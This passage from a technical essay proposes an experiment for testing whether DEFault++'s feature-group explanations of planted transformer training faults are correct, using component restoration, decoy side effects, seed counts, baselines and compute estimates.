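| Zhang and colleagues' color counter | Exactly which pixels count | Whether trained networks are similar |
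| Compiled transformers | What each component does | Whether trained networks are similar |
| Rao and colleagues' grids | Which regions cannot matter | What matters in the remaining region |
| Jumelet and Zuidema's grammars | Which symbols the rule connects | How the network applies the rule |
| Bal's small network | The true direction of every feature | How often large models behave this way |

All of these designs test what a network uses or represents, but none tests whether a feature causes the outcome that the network predicts. In Zhou and colleagues' images, the label caused the watermark, because the researchers chose the label first and then added the watermark to match. An attribution method with a perfect score on those images would have found an effect of the label.

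### An experiment for transformer faults

Jahan and colleagues suggest improving their evaluation by adding independently validated annotations of the correct feature groups and by designing controlled faults whose effects on the features are known. The controlled faults are the better starting point because their results can also be used to check the annotations.

Earlier fault-injection tools provide part of the method. DeepFD plants five common training faults to produce labeled examples, and PyTorchFI changes individual numbers or bits to test how well a model tolerates errors. DeepCrime changes a model's source code and repeats the training several times, since a fault can look harmful with one random seed and harmless with another. In each case, researchers know which fault they introduced and can measure its overall effect, but the tools don't show how the fault produced that effect.

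Suppose a researcher plants a fault from DEFault++'s benchmark, the collection of planted faults that supplied the tool's training data. A transformer normally divides its attention scores by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the fault removes this step. When d is 64, the scores are eight times too large.

To find which feature groups a fault changed, the researcher trains a faulty model and a clean one from the same random seed, measures all 12 groups in both, and repeats this with other seeds. Jahan and colleagues used five pairs of runs, which is just enough for one one-sided test at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/32. Testing 12 groups lowers the cutoff to 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Each group could also shift in either direction, so the tests should be two-sided, and the smallest possible p-value with n pairs is then 2/2ⁿ. The researcher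 would need at least nine pairs to get below the cutoff.

**2. Restore one component at a time.** To find out which changes do the damage, the researcher trains the faulty model again while giving one component the values it had in the matching clean run. The share of the damage that this repairs is

(restored accuracy − faulty accuracy) / (clean accuracy − faulty accuracy).

The reverse experiment copies the component's faulty values into the clean run and measures how much of the damage appears. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like.

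| Group | Did it change? | Faulty run after restoring it | Clean run after copying in its faulty values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 80% |
| Attention scores | Yes | 80% | 70% |
| Attention weights, computed from the scores | Yes | 80% | 70% |
| Queries and keys | Yes | 71% | 79% |
| Step time | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| Embeddings | No | 70% | 80% |

Four groups changed, but only the scores and the weights carry most of the damage. Both pass the restoration test because the damage goes through one and then the other. For the same reason, restoring the model's final output would repair everything, whatever the fault was. The researcher therefore has to record the order of the components, and give more credit to an explanation that names an early component that carries the damage than to one that names only the output.

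A fault in the queries, keys and values can also cause damage by two routes at once, through the attention scores and through the content that attention passes along. If either route alone can cause all the damage, restoring only one repairs nothing, just as removing one signal changed nothing in the OR classifier. The researcher should therefore restore pairs of components as well. Nine of the 12 groups correspond to components, which gives 36 pairs.

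The other three groups describe the whole run and need separate treatment. The validation performance group includes the accuracy that the experiment is meant to explain, so restoring it would be meaningless. Another group includes step time, which the researcher can change by using a faster or slower machine.

Copying values during training can also block the error signals that pass backward through later layers to adjust earlier ones. The researcher can avoid this by adding the difference between the clean and faulty values as a constant, which changes the value but lets the signals through. As a control, the researcher should also copy values between two clean runs with different seeds, to check whether the copying itself lowers accuracy.

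**3. Decoys.** A *decoy* is a side effect that the researcher varies independently of the fault. Jahan and colleagues' benchmark can already force a model to use a slow but valid attention routine. Using that routine in half of the clean runs and half of the faulty ones would break the link between step time and the missing division.

The accuracy of the diagnostic model from the coding-mistake example would fall from 98% to about 51% on such runs. An explanation that still ranked step time first would be correct about that model, and the decoys would have shown that the model relies on a side effect. The researcher should run this test before retraining the model, since retraining could change which features it relies on.

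The 1,318 planted faults that Jahan and colleagues discarded might supply more decoys, because some of them probably changed a model's internal measurements without changing its accuracy much. The researcher would have to retest them with more seeds, since five pairs of runs could have missed a real effect.

The fourth step is to establish what the diagnostic model uses. Ablation can't provide an independent answer, because it is the test being examined. The researcher could borrow Rao and colleagues' approach and give one group of measurements the same constant values in every run, both in training and in use. Those measurements would then contain no information, so the explanation shouldn't assign them any importance.

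DEFault++ might fail this test. It passes information between related groups before it calculates their scores, so the attention-score group could receive credit for evidence that came from the queries and keys. Jahan and colleagues' definition allows for this, since their scores describe the groups after they have exchanged information, but a developer who reads the explanation may not realize that. A researcher could also write a simple diagnostic rule by hand and apply the same scoring method to it, as Zhang and colleagues did with colors.

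**5. Scoring the explanation against each list.** The researcher now has three lists of groups: those that changed, those that carried the damage and those that the diagnostic model used. For each list, the score should include how many of the groups named by the explanation are on the list and how many of the list's groups the explanation missed.

Random groups show how easy it is to match each list by chance. If three of the 12 groups are carriers, a random pair includes at least one carrier 45% of the time, but both are carriers only 5% of the time. If a fault changes six of the groups, both groups in a random pair are changed 23% of the time.

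A fairer baseline would be a lookup table that always returns the feature group for the diagnosed component, such as the attention group for a masking fault. It would probably beat random groups easily, using only the diagnosis and no data from the run. If DEFault++'s explanations did no better than the table, they would add nothing to the diagnosis.

The experiment looks feasible. Building the benchmark took 54,850 training runs and about 27,000 GPU-hours, or roughly half a GPU-hour per run. One encoder model and one task give 40 root causes to test. With nine seeds per root cause and 19 runs per seed (one faulty, nine with a restored component and nine with a copied fault), the experiment would take 6,840 runs, or about 3,400 GPU-hours. Testing pairs of components would take several times more compute, so the researcher might test pairs only for faults that no single restoration repairs.

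### What annotators could add

Researchers can't plant every kind of real bug, so human annotations would still be useful. But an annotator may choose the feature groups that make the best story. Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement with human judgment is evidence only that an explanation is plausible, because people and models can reach the same answer in different ways.

Annotators could work from the code change alone, before seeing DEFault++'s explanation, and write down predictions such as "restoring the attention scores will repair most of the damage." The researcher could then test those predictions on planted faults and measure how often each annotator is right. Real bugs with a published fix also allow a partial check, because the fixed version serves as the clean run. Jahan and colleagues reproduced 11 such bugs.

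### Limits of built cases

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. DEFault++ did well on planted faults but found the correct root cause for only 4 of the 11 real bugs. Its explanations could also be worse on real bugs. Jumelet and Zuidema found that a method can recover a planted structure perfectly and then give unclear results on real language. A good score on planted faults would be evidence about faults of those kinds in models of the benchmark's size, which is at most 125 million parameters.

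Real programs can also have several faults at once, while Jahan and colleagues planted only one per run. The 40 root causes for encoder models form 780 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, and the effect of a pair may not be the sum of its parts. Suppose one mistake makes the attention scores eight times too large and another makes the queries eight times too small. The scores come out about right, so the two mistakes together do little harm, and fixing only one of them would make the model worse.
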